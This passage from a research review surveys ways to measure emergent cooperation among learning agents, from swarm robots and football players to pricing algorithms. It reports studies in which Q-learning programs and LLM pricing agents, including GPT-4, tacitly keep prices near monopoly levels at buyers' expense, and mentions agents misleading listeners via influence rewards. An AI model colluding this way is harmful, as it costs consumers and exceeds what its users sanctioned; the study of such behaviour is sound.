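All three versions beat agents with only their own reward in both games. This is good evidence that the bonus helped, since no agent earned anything for another's apples. None beat the earlier method in both games, but only the earlier method needs agents to see one another's rewards. The *Harvest* results leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those runs had very high group totals because apples last more easily with one fewer harvester.

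In one *Cleanup* run, the agent with the bonus moved only to go after apples, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there were apples outside the neighbour's own view. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples, which never ran out. Agents with the bonus opened the box in 88% of runs, and agents without it never did.

### Why influence can harm the agent influenced

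The formula measures how much $j$'s behaviour changes, regardless of whether $j$ gains. In the door example, $k$ earns 0.53 bits whether it opens or shuts the door. A robot that lunges at its neighbours could also score well by making them turn aside. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point about their reward.

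Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem. The listener's choice of action is trained only on its own reward, so the listener can learn to ignore unhelpful messages. Agents that responded more to messages earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest* across 100 combinations of settings and random starts. This supports their argument, but some combinations may have produced better learners, which both listened more and picked more apples. Jaques and colleagues also note that the listener's protection depends on repeated meetings, because a speaker loses no future influence by lying to a listener it will not meet again.

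A direct remedy is to measure the benefit too. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, pay agent $j$

$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j}\left[\alpha\,PI_{j\to k} + \beta\,PI_{j\to k}\,r_k + \gamma\,VI_{j\to k}\right]$$

$PI$ is influence on $k$'s policy, much as before, and $r_k$ is $k$'s reward. $VI$ is the change in $k$'s expected total reward due to information from $j$, so it is negative when the influence hurts $k$. Agents trained with this influence reward did better than agents trained without it in a game designed to test exploration. But if $\beta$ or $\gamma$ is above zero, each agent earns more when others do well, so the designer has given agents an incentive to help each other. In a swarm with no cooperative goal, $VI$ is more useful as a measurement made after training. A positive value would show that one agent's behaviour benefits another, though the benefit could still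 be a by-product.

### Moving a footballer's teammate

A researcher can also change what one agent sees without changing any of the agents. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, did this with simulated two-a-side football. Each player received simple individual rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, plus a reward for goals scored and a penalty for goals conceded. A population of 32 players trained together, and players that lost too often inherited settings from stronger ones, including the weight on each reward. Players were not directly rewarded for passing, but goals and wins belong to the team, so they had a mixture of individual and shared rewards.

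Early in training, both players chased the ball. Later, they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. These statistics can't show whether the passes were deliberate, because Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two players from the same team kicked the ball in succession.

They therefore replaced part of a player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten valid alternatives and measured how much the player's policy changed, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ball's position mattered most. From about 5 billion training steps, the teammate's position mattered increasingly, and it had a larger effect than either opponent's. The method worked only for players without memory, since a player with memory would still have information about the real positions.

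A policy can depend on a teammate's position without helping the teammate, so Liu and colleagues also tested a situation where passing was clearly the better choice. One player had the ball with two opponents in front of it, and a teammate stood either to the left or to the right. They counted passes and interceptions over 100 episodes of each arrangement. After 5 billion training steps, there were 0 passes and 100 interceptions in one arrangement, and 31 passes and 90 interceptions in the other. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 passes and 24 interceptions in one, and 56 passes and 27 interceptions in the other. At first the player tried to dribble regardless of where its teammate stood, but later it tried to pass. This is stronger evidence of teamwork than the match statistics because the experimenters chose where the teammate stood.

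### Replacing partners in recent work

Recent studies often swap a partner and measure the team's score. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to interpret that score carefully. Four agents with a shared reward had to predict one another's actions. Agents that could see what their two neighbours had just done scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without. "Blind" agents, which observed nothing, scored 8.94 and 9.23 respectively. The agents had settled into fixed, predictable routines, so they had little need to observe one another.

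Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with others that followed fixed rules. All the scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. The blind agents' scores fell just as far, though these agents could not respond to anyone, so the drop shows only that the agents relied on their old partners' habits, not that they had been responding to them. Agents that adapt to whoever they meet should lose less. Tessera and colleagues also trained new agents from the start with two partners that began each run at a random point in a repeating cycle. Agents with memory learned to work out the cycle, and blind agents did not.

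A task may not require agents to respond to each other, even if they do. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that agents in a popular team-battle benchmark could win many scenarios while seeing only their own identity and the time step.

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, used swaps to find out whether two predators did better as a pair than their individual skills would explain. One predator could catch prey alone. In some teams, each predator learned from its own reward, and in others from the team's summed reward. If $C_{AB}$ is the captures per step by predators $A$ and $B$ together, and $R$ stands for a partner that moves at random, their measure amounts to

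$$C_{AB} - C_{AR} - C_{RB} + C_{RR}$$

Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises the rate to 0.05. Each trained predator adds 0.03, so two should reach 0.08 without any teamwork. Only the part of their capture rate above 0.08 counts as a gain from hunting together.

On a five-by-five grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. Only two combinations produced a pair that did better than its members' separate contributions would explain. In both, each predator had its own reward, and the gain disappeared when the predators stopped making the occasional random moves left over from training. No combination produced such a gain on an eight-by-eight grid. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey will often arrive together, so joint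 captures alone are poor evidence of cooperation.

The larger grid also produced a false sign of coordination. When several actions looked equally good, some predators always took the first on the list, a move to the right, while others chose at random. Neither kind coordinated, but the moves of predators that always took the first action depended more on each other in all 12 combinations tested.

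The same kind of test works on teams of language models. Destefanis and Aste changed one coding agent's prompt to name it coordinator and left its teammates' prompts alone. All the agents shared a joint task. The teammates did not start routing their messages through the coordinator, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. The result held in further runs that kept the agents away from the hidden grading files.

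Destefanis and Aste also ran many set-ups twice with the same model and prompts. On one task, the two batches gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size. If one batch had contained the altered agent, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the change. The comparison in the fourth step therefore needs many unaltered runs to show how much the group varies on its own.

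## Measuring help that costs the helper

If an experimenter sends a robot out of the nest and an incoming forager waits, this shows that the forager responds to the robot. But the forager may lose nothing by waiting, since it also avoids a collision. The strictest measures therefore compare a helper's reward with the reward it would have received by not helping. These measures suit agents that have individual rewards. When agents share a reward, the helper also receives the group's gain, so helping need not be a sacrifice.

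*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* uses "altruism" for help that lowers the helper's own fitness, so the helper's loss is permanent. In a social dilemma, by contrast, agents can all end up better off if they all hold back from a quick gain. The biologists' definition counts both as cooperation if the behaviour evolved partly because it benefits others.

### Robots that could give their food away

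In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when altruism should spread. Let $c$ be what the helper loses, $b$ what the recipients gain, and $r$ their relatedness, which is how much more likely they are than random members of the population to carry the helper's genes. Relatedness is 1 between clones and 0 between strangers. Hamilton's rule states that helping evolves when

$$rb > c$$

Biologists can rarely measure $b$ and $c$ in nature. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set both values in simulations of groups of eight small wheeled robots. Each group's arena held eight food items, which the robots had to push to a white wall. The 33 connection weights of each robot's neural network evolved. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and a third decided whether the robot kept or shared each item it delivered.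 Keeping an item earned the robot $c$, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split $b$ equally among the other seven. Each robot's fitness counted only what that robot received, so this was an own reward.

The researchers used cloning to set the relatedness of each group of eight robots, from 0 for eight unrelated robots to 1 for eight copies of one robot. To get 0.75, they grouped seven copies of one robot with one unrelated robot. When one of the seven shares an item, six of the seven recipients are its copies, but when the unrelated robot shares, none are. The average over all eight robots is $(7 \times 6/7 + 0)/8 = 0.75$. Other mixtures gave values close to 0.5 and 0.25.

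Waibel and colleagues tested the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The first robots had random genes and shared about half their food.

Sharing then rose close to 1 wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$, and fell close to 0 wherever it was smaller. When $c/b$ was 0.01, for example, robots shared nearly everything at a relatedness of 0.25 or more, and almost nothing at a relatedness of 0. Where $r$ equalled $c/b$, the rule predicts that selection will favour neither keeping nor sharing. There, sharing did not differ significantly from its starting level of 0.5, and it varied far more between populations. A standardised measure of that variation was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and 0.015 where it was smaller.

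The result at equality is the most convincing part of the experiment, because many theories would predict that relatives share more, but few would predict the point at which that preference disappears. The rule also held even though it usually assumes that each mutation has a small effect, and more than 40% of the single mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. However, the payoffs were unusually simple. A shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared, which is often not true among animals.

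The unrelated groups matter most to a swarm designer because they come closest to agents that learn separately on their own reward, and they hardly shared at all. Designers often load the same controller into every robot, which makes relatedness 1. A controller then spreads according to the total its copies earn, so selecting robots on their individual scores amounts to giving the group a shared reward. If such a swarm shares food, the sharing is genuine, but the designer has built in a cooperative goal by copying the controller.

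*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares how often robots helped with how often they would help by chance. Its foraging robots worked in pairs and had no memory, so they could not return favours. The researchers measured the chance rate by making the partner invisible. Clones came to help each other a great deal, while unrelated robots helped less than chance, which means they avoided helping.

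### A payoff table for learned policies

Waibel's robots had one output that determined whether they kept or shared, but most learned behaviour has no such output. A forager that gives way at the nest makes hundreds of small movements, and no single movement is the cooperative act. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies.

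Game theorists describe a two-player dilemma with four payoffs. $R$ goes to each of two cooperators and $P$ to each of two defectors. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. The game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S$$

and if, in addition, $T > R$ or $P > S$. If $T > R$, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which Leibo and colleagues call greed. If $P > S$, a player is better off defecting against a defector, which they call fear. When both hold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

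Here are invented payoffs for two foragers at the nest entrance, in items delivered per hour by the robot in the left column.

| | Other robot gives way | Other robot pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | $R = 30$ | $S = 5$ |
| Pushes | $T = 40$ | $P = 10$ |

All the conditions hold, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, a robot that helps by giving way instead of pushing loses 10 items if the other robot also gives way (40 to 30) and 5 if the other pushes (10 to 5). The other robot gains 25 items in the first case and 30 in the second.

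Leibo and colleagues fill in such a table from trained agents:

1. Choose a behavioural measure and two thresholds. Policies below one threshold count as cooperating and those above the other as defecting, and any in between get no label.
2. Draw policies from each group, play them against each other in every combination, and average their rewards to estimate $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$.
3. Check whether the four numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma.

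In the game *Gathering*, two agents each earn 1 point for every apple they pick. An agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. Hitting earns no points. The behavioural measure is how often an agent fires while both are in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Most settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

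The firing rate alone is a poor measure of restraint. Where apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival brings no gain, so an agent that never fires gives nothing up. The payoff table identifies the settings where an agent loses reward by not firing, but it does not show that any agent learned to accept that loss. Leibo and colleagues took their cooperative policies from training in settings with plentiful apples and short removals, where agents gave up almost nothing by not firing, and then measured how those policies performed in other settings.

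Agents can also hold fire because they lack skill. In *Gathering*, agents with larger neural networks fired more often, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In *Wolfpack*, the other game, two wolves hunt a prey, and each wolf near the capture earns a larger reward if both are near. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, where hunting together is the harder skill. *Wolfpack* is also weaker evidence of unrequested cooperation, because its designers built this bonus into the reward.

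### Profit between competition and monopoly

Rival sellers face a similar dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing programs that each learned only from their own profit and could not communicate.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations. A program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often over time. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

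They score the outcome by its place between two reference points:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the profit when each seller charges its best price against the other's in a single round (the Nash equilibrium), and $\pi^M$ is the profit when both charge what a monopolist owning both firms would. If each seller would earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, and the sellers earn 28, then $\Delta = (28 - 20)/(30 - 20) = 0.8$.

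Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the index ran from about 0.7 to 0.9. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

A high index doesn't prove that sellers are colluding, because programs that never learned to compete would also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing conditions that collusion depends on. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and their index was only slightly above the roughly 0.12 that rounding to the allowed prices can produce by itself. They also trained programs that gave less weight to future profits, which makes later punishment a weaker threat. The index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 when a profit one period away counted for only 35% as much as a profit now, though it rose slightly when future profits counted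 for even less.

### The forced price cut

The main test looks at what happens when somebody undercuts:

1. Let the two programs settle on their prices.
2. Force one of them to cut its price for a single period, to whatever would earn most in that period.
3. Hand control back to it, and record both prices as they evolve.
4. Add up the cheater's profits, giving later ones less weight, and compare the total with what it would have earned without the cut.

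In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The cheater ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically losing 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones. Economists use this pattern to distinguish collusion from a failure to compete.

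### Punishment, or a path that always leads back

Critics Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, then forced the price up and found that this also set off price wars. A price rise by one seller helps the other, so punishing it is odd. Epivent and Lambin add that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from those too.

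*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated both tests on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners with learning switched off. The original pattern held: after a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. But a forced price rise led to the same drop and return in most pairs.

The likely reason is that once such programs stop learning, the last two prices determine the next two, so each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one. The researchers traced every route and found that in 914 pairs they all end in the same place, so prices in those pairs must return after any disturbance. Even programs with random tables returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

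Calvano and colleagues noticed in 2020 that prices return to the cooperative level after nearly any change, and they took this as a sign that cooperation was robust. They also pointed out that after a small cut both prices fall further before they recover, which wouldn't be expected if the system were only drifting back to rest. This counts against simple drift, but it doesn't show that the low prices serve to deter cheating, since a price rise leads to them as well.

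Deterrence depends on whether cheating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan for each program against its partner's fixed strategy, with no limit on how long it could deviate. That plan earned 17.5% more on average than the program's actual behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already following their best plan. Most of the others could have earned more by deviating but had never tried the right sequence of prices.

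This result conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' finding that, in about half of their sessions, both programs played their best response on the path they followed, with an average loss of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check considered only a single changed price followed by a return to the old strategy. Their own programs also trained for a fixed 2 million steps rather than until their strategies stopped changing. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap would remain with full training.

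Calvano and colleagues have defended the label of collusion against a different objection, that high prices come from the way programs explore. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) maintain that programs which explore at random do learn to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that other programs can reach high prices where collusion is impossible. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found punishment in every run it retained, with less variation than in the 2020 experiment. Its test was again a cut to the best price for one period, so it doesn't answer the finding that a longer plan would be profitable.

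The test can also miss high prices that don't depend on punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can sustain such prices. A researcher should therefore force a price rise as well as a cut, and compute the best plan against the frozen partner. On present evidence, the Q-learners do charge high prices and react to a simple undercut, but the claim that they avoid undercutting because it would be unprofitable is doubtful.

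The high prices depend on which programs are paired. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered as the programs kept learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off and measured prices instead of profits, and their index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which limits their use in real shops, but language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market. They instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

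Prices rose well above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated that profit came first, and were lower when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In a 2026 test added by Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agents earned 27.19 on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index is therefore $4.90/11.46$, or about 0.43, but it would be 0.60 using the median profit of 29.19. A 2025 follow-up by Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

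To learn why the agents kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by nearly as much. So the agents keep prices up partly because they expect retaliation, but this doesn't show whether a rival would retaliate. The evidence for retaliation comes from ordinary runs, in which an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price, weakly under one set of instructions and very weakly under the other.

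Mixed markets may be less prone to this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the impatient one has more reason to undercut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival, where margins rose once both stations used pricing software but not when only one did.

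### Who pays for the cooperation

The sellers gain at their customers' expense. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) makes such a loss part of its definition of collusion, which requires that agents earn more than in the Nash equilibrium and that a third party ends up with less as a result.

In the market that both Calvano's and Fish's teams used, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the two sellers' combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5 in Fish and colleagues' units, a gain of 22.9. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, falls from about 71.5 to 32.7. Buyers therefore lose 38.8, or about 1.7 for every 1 that the sellers gain. An index of 1 means that the sellers cooperate perfectly, but it is also the worst of these outcomes for buyers and sellers combined.

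None of these measures can show that cooperation is good, because each counts only the agents that somebody chose to include. For example, a payoff table for the two foragers that hold the nest entrance for each other would leave out the other eighteen, which are worse off as a result.

### When nobody knows the payoffs

Waibel and colleagues chose the cost and benefit of sharing, Leibo and colleagues read the rewards from their own game, and Calvano and colleagues could calculate the competitive and monopoly profits. An engineer with a finished swarm may not have such figures, but can estimate the cost and benefit of help by experiment if each agent's score is available. With all learning off, the engineer stops one robot from giving way and reruns the swarm many times. The rise in that robot's own score is the cost of its help, and the fall in the others' scores is the benefit. This also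 works for a task-free objective, such as each agent predicting its own sensor readings, because the cost is then the loss in prediction accuracy.

When it is unclear which behaviour counts as help, an engineer can retrain one agent while its partners stay fixed. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes this test for pricing programs, and it needs no model of the market. If the rivals' strategies keep prices high, the retrained program learns to exploit them. If the rivals already compete, it finds nothing to exploit. A gain from retraining could mean that the agent had been holding back or that it had never discovered the better policy, the same ambiguity found with the Q-learners. If the agents can't be rerun, *Learning to Charge More* suggests a statistical audit that a regulator could apply to the data that pricing algorithms collect.

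When researchers can't measure even the agents' scores, they have to use a stand-in. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) uses long-term field records to show that birds that help raise other pairs' chicks survive less well. For robots, the stand-in could be time or battery charge. But a foraging robot loses nothing by waiting ten seconds if it had no food to fetch, so the engineer also needs to know what it would otherwise have done.

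## Objectives that reward influence or predictability instead of a task

Measuring what an agent gives up by helping requires a reward that it could lose, such as food or profit. Researchers have also trained agents on objectives that specify no task. Sperati and colleagues evolved three robots this way, but their objective rewarded the robots for moving in ways that depended on one another. Empowerment and surprise minimisation don't score dependence between agents. Empowerment rewards an agent's influence over its own sensor readings, and surprise minimisation rewards its ability to predict them. Group behaviour can still emerge, because much of what an agent senses in a swarm is other agents.

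### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can pass to its own later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1}$ are the agent's next $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is its sensor reading after them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ it could use to choose them. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

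Suppose a robot can step north, south, east or west and senses its own position. On open floor, its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the steps fail and leave it in place, so it can produce only three sensor readings and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If other robots block it on all sides, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the position sensor breaks, even if the robot can still move. Empowerment depends on what the robot could do, whether or not it does it, so a robot that never leaves the middle of the floor still has 2 bits.

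Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, first asked when two agents gain empowerment from each other's presence. They put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap round. Each agent sensed its own position and between none and all six bits of the other's, with some noise. The agents' body sizes varied, and a move failed if it would make the bodies overlap. Empowerment rose only if the agents could collide and could also sense something of each other's position. It rose further as they shared more information. It also rose with body size until the agents were too large to move much, and then fell.

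The gain was tiny, at most about 0.016 bits, and it appeared only when the agents could both collide with and sense each other. The geometry largely explains why. Capdepuy and colleagues used "blind" empowerment, which assumes that an agent chooses its actions in the same way whatever it senses. On a wrapped grid where every starting square is equally likely, knowing an agent's last move doesn't help you guess where it is now. If the agents can't collide, the same is true of both agents' positions together. Collisions change this, because an agent that has just tried to move right is more likely to have the other in some relative positions than in others. Only an agent that senses the other can register the difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents would seek each other out, and its agents didn't choose their moves, since the researchers tabulated every possible one.

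The second experiment put many one-square agents on a larger grid, where they moved at random and sensed how crowded their surroundings were. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full, and highest in between. An agent on an empty grid can go anywhere, but its sensor readings hardly change, while an agent on a full grid has plenty to sense but can't move. When Capdepuy and colleagues used context-dependent empowerment, which lets an agent choose its actions separately for each sensor reading, the density with the highest empowerment also depended on the sensors.

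In the third experiment, the agents acted on the measure. A thousand agents shared a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 squares, and each sensed only the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. The experiment repeated the following steps:

1. Agents move a million times in total, at first at random. The program records which sensor readings follow from which actions.
2. The program uses all the records so far to work out the empowerment of each sensor reading.
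3. In the next million moves, each agent tries out every action virtually and takes the one that leads to the reading with the highest empowerment.

The agents formed dense clusters, clusters surrounded by a ring of agents, regions of different density, and groups that repeatedly tightened and loosened. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, empowerment rose quickly between about the 65th and 130th rounds as dense clusters formed, and the clusters then faded. No structure was permanent. The clustering probably occurs because a step changes an agent's number of neighbours only where the density is uneven, so agents rewarded for moves with a detectable effect tend to move to the edges of crowds.

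This objective is task-free and each agent pursues it individually, so it is a fair test of what arises without a cooperative goal. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that it may be a good drive towards collaborative behaviour, but their results show only that the agents coordinated, since each one's moves depended on how many others were near. The experiment did not measure whether any agent's behaviour raised its neighbours' empowerment. A researcher could check this by making some agents move at random and recording whether the others lose empowerment.

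Even a gain might be a by-product. For example, a forager might block the nest's only exit and trap another robot inside. The trapped robot has little empowerment, but the forager's score doesn't include that loss. If the forager then moves to open floor, where it has more options, it frees the other robot without being rewarded for doing so. The method would also be hard to transfer to real robots, because the simulated agents could test the exact result of every move before making it.

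### Minimising surprise

Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, reward agents for predicting their own sensor readings. The fitness is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{TNR}\sum_{t,\,n,\,r}\left|\,s_r^n(t) - p_r^n(t)\,\right|$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps, $N$ the number of agents, $R$ the number of sensors on each, $s_r^n(t)$ the reading of sensor $r$ on agent $n$, and $p_r^n(t)$ the agent's prediction of it. The sum runs over every step, agent and sensor, so the fitness is 1 minus the average error. If an agent has 14 on-off sensors and predicts 12 of them correctly, it scores $12/14 \approx 0.86$ for that step.

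Each agent has two neural networks. The actor chooses the next action from the current sensor readings and the last action. The predictor takes the current readings and the action just chosen, and forecasts the next readings. Fitness depends only on the accuracy of the forecasts, so an actor survives if its behaviour leads to readings that the predictor forecasts well. This can happen because the predictor learns what the behaviour produces or because the behaviour changes to fit the predictions, and Kaiser and Hamann say it is generally difficult to tell which.

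The objective specifies no task, but it amounts to a shared reward, as with Waibel's cloned robots, because all the agents in a swarm run copies of the same two networks and $F$ averages over all the agents. An agent that stays still makes its neighbours' readings easier to predict, so the controller that keeps it still also gets credit for their accuracy.

In the main experiment, 100 agents moved on a wrapped square grid with sides of 11 to 30 cells. At each step, an agent either turned 90 degrees or moved one cell forward, unless that cell was occupied. Its 14 sensors detected whether nearby cells were occupied. Each run evolved 50 controllers for 100 generations. Kaiser and Hamann tested each controller ten times for 500 steps and kept its worst score. They did 50 runs for each grid size.

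The median best prediction accuracy ranged from 0.71 on the 15 × 15 grid to 0.93 on the 29 × 29 grid, but a high score on this objective can simply mean that most cells were empty. On the larger grid, 100 agents fill only about 12% of the cells, so if they were scattered at random, an agent that always predicted "empty" would score about 0.88. On the smaller grid, it would score about 0.56. Evolution therefore improved on this baseline by about 0.05 on the larger grid and about 0.15 on the smaller one.

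### Nine patterns and what produced them

Kaiser and Hamann sorted the final arrangements into nine patterns:

- three kinds of grouping (one cluster, several separate clusters, and loosely connected clusters)
- lines of three or more agents, and pairs
- squares and triangular lattices, in which agents keep regular gaps
- random dispersion, in which agents have few or no neighbours
- swirls, which are blocks of four agents that each face the next

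Agents in these patterns stay in place in one of two ways. In a line or a pair, the agents at the ends face inwards, so every attempt to move forward fails. In squares and lattices, agents turn on the spot. Either way, their sensor readings hardly change.

The patterns that appeared depended on density. On small, crowded grids, nearly all swarms formed groups. As the grid grew, pairs, lines and dispersion became more common. The grid with sides of 16 had the most variety, with seven of the nine patterns. Squares, lattices and swirls were rare on every grid, probably because they need several agents in exact positions.

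Kaiser and Hamann compared evolution with a random search that used the same number of evaluations. For each grid size, they generated 5,000 random controllers, kept the one that predicted best, and repeated this 50 times. The evolved controllers predicted better on every grid, but their mix of patterns differed significantly from that of the best random controllers on only two of the 20 grid sizes, those with sides of 12 and 20. With 50 runs spread over nine patterns, the test could miss moderate differences, and over all grids together, evolution produced lines, pairs and squares more often than random search. It also placed a larger share of the swarm in the main pattern on grids with sides of 19 or more.

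On every grid except the smallest, randomly chosen controllers produced a different mix of patterns from controllers selected for accuracy. Selecting for predictability therefore affected the patterns, but many generations of refinement often added little to their variety. Most of what selection didn't explain came from the density, the sensors and the rule that an occupied cell stops an agent. A tidy line of robots therefore doesn't show that they slowly learned to form it together.

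Sensor noise also removed the more intricate patterns. When Kaiser and Hamann flipped 15% of the readings at random on the 20 × 20 grid, all 20 runs ended in random dispersion, compared with 40% of runs without noise. Lines survived the loss of agents better. When the researchers removed 12 agents from a swarm in which 82% had formed lines, the share in lines fell to 69%, then recovered to about 80% within 500 steps. The agents therefore respond to gaps left by others, which is evidence of coordination that a picture of the finished line wouldn't provide.

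### Novelty search

Another task-free objective rewards controllers for doing something new. Novelty search keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores a controller by how far its behaviour is from the nearest ones:

$$\rho(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \text{dist}(i, \mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is one of the $K$ behaviours closest to that of controller $i$. Kaiser and Hamann used $K = 10$ and described each behaviour by 14 numbers, each the average reading of one sensor across the swarm at the last step.

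Kaiser and Hamann compared novelty search with minimising surprise on grids with sides of 15 and 20. Across all 250,000 controllers it produced on each grid, novelty search found more kinds of pattern, but a smaller share of the swarm usually took part in them. This comparison favours novelty search on variety because it includes 5,000 times as many of its controllers. When Kaiser and Hamann kept only the 50 novelty-search controllers with the most complete patterns, those patterns were more complete than the ones from minimising surprise, but most were simple groupings. They point out that choosing the best novelty-search controller for each pattern would beat minimising surprise on both variety and completeness. That choice would depend on someone's list of patterns, much as counting useful events depends on a list of events.

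Neither objective depends on whether anyone benefits. Novelty search could reward a swarm for queuing at the nest entrance, but it would reward an equally novel traffic jam just as much.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

A designer who wants a particular pattern can set some or all of the predictions by hand. To produce lines, Kaiser and Hamann fixed the predictions for the four cells directly ahead of and behind each agent to "occupied" and let the predictor supply the other ten. They then fixed all 14, with "empty" for the cells to the sides.

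| Share of runs that formed lines | Sides of 15 | Sides of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions free | 20% | 25% |
| Four predictions fixed | 36% | 90% |
| All 14 predictions fixed | 100% | 100% |

With four predictions fixed, the other runs on the smaller grid all ended in groupings, because an agent in a cluster also has neighbours ahead of it and behind it. With all 14 fixed, an agent has nothing left to predict and scores by making its surroundings match the designer's template. Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that this is a special form of task-specific fitness function. Because the score is still averaged over the whole swarm, the agents now share a reward for forming lines, so the lines are no longer evidence of unrequested behaviour.

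### The dark-room objection

Critics of surprise minimisation ask why an agent wouldn't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Kaiser and Hamann reply that an organism whose model of the world doesn't include dark rooms would be surprised to find itself in one. They add that in a swarm, the other agents are part of each agent's surroundings, so their actions keep changing what it senses and can trigger more active behaviour.

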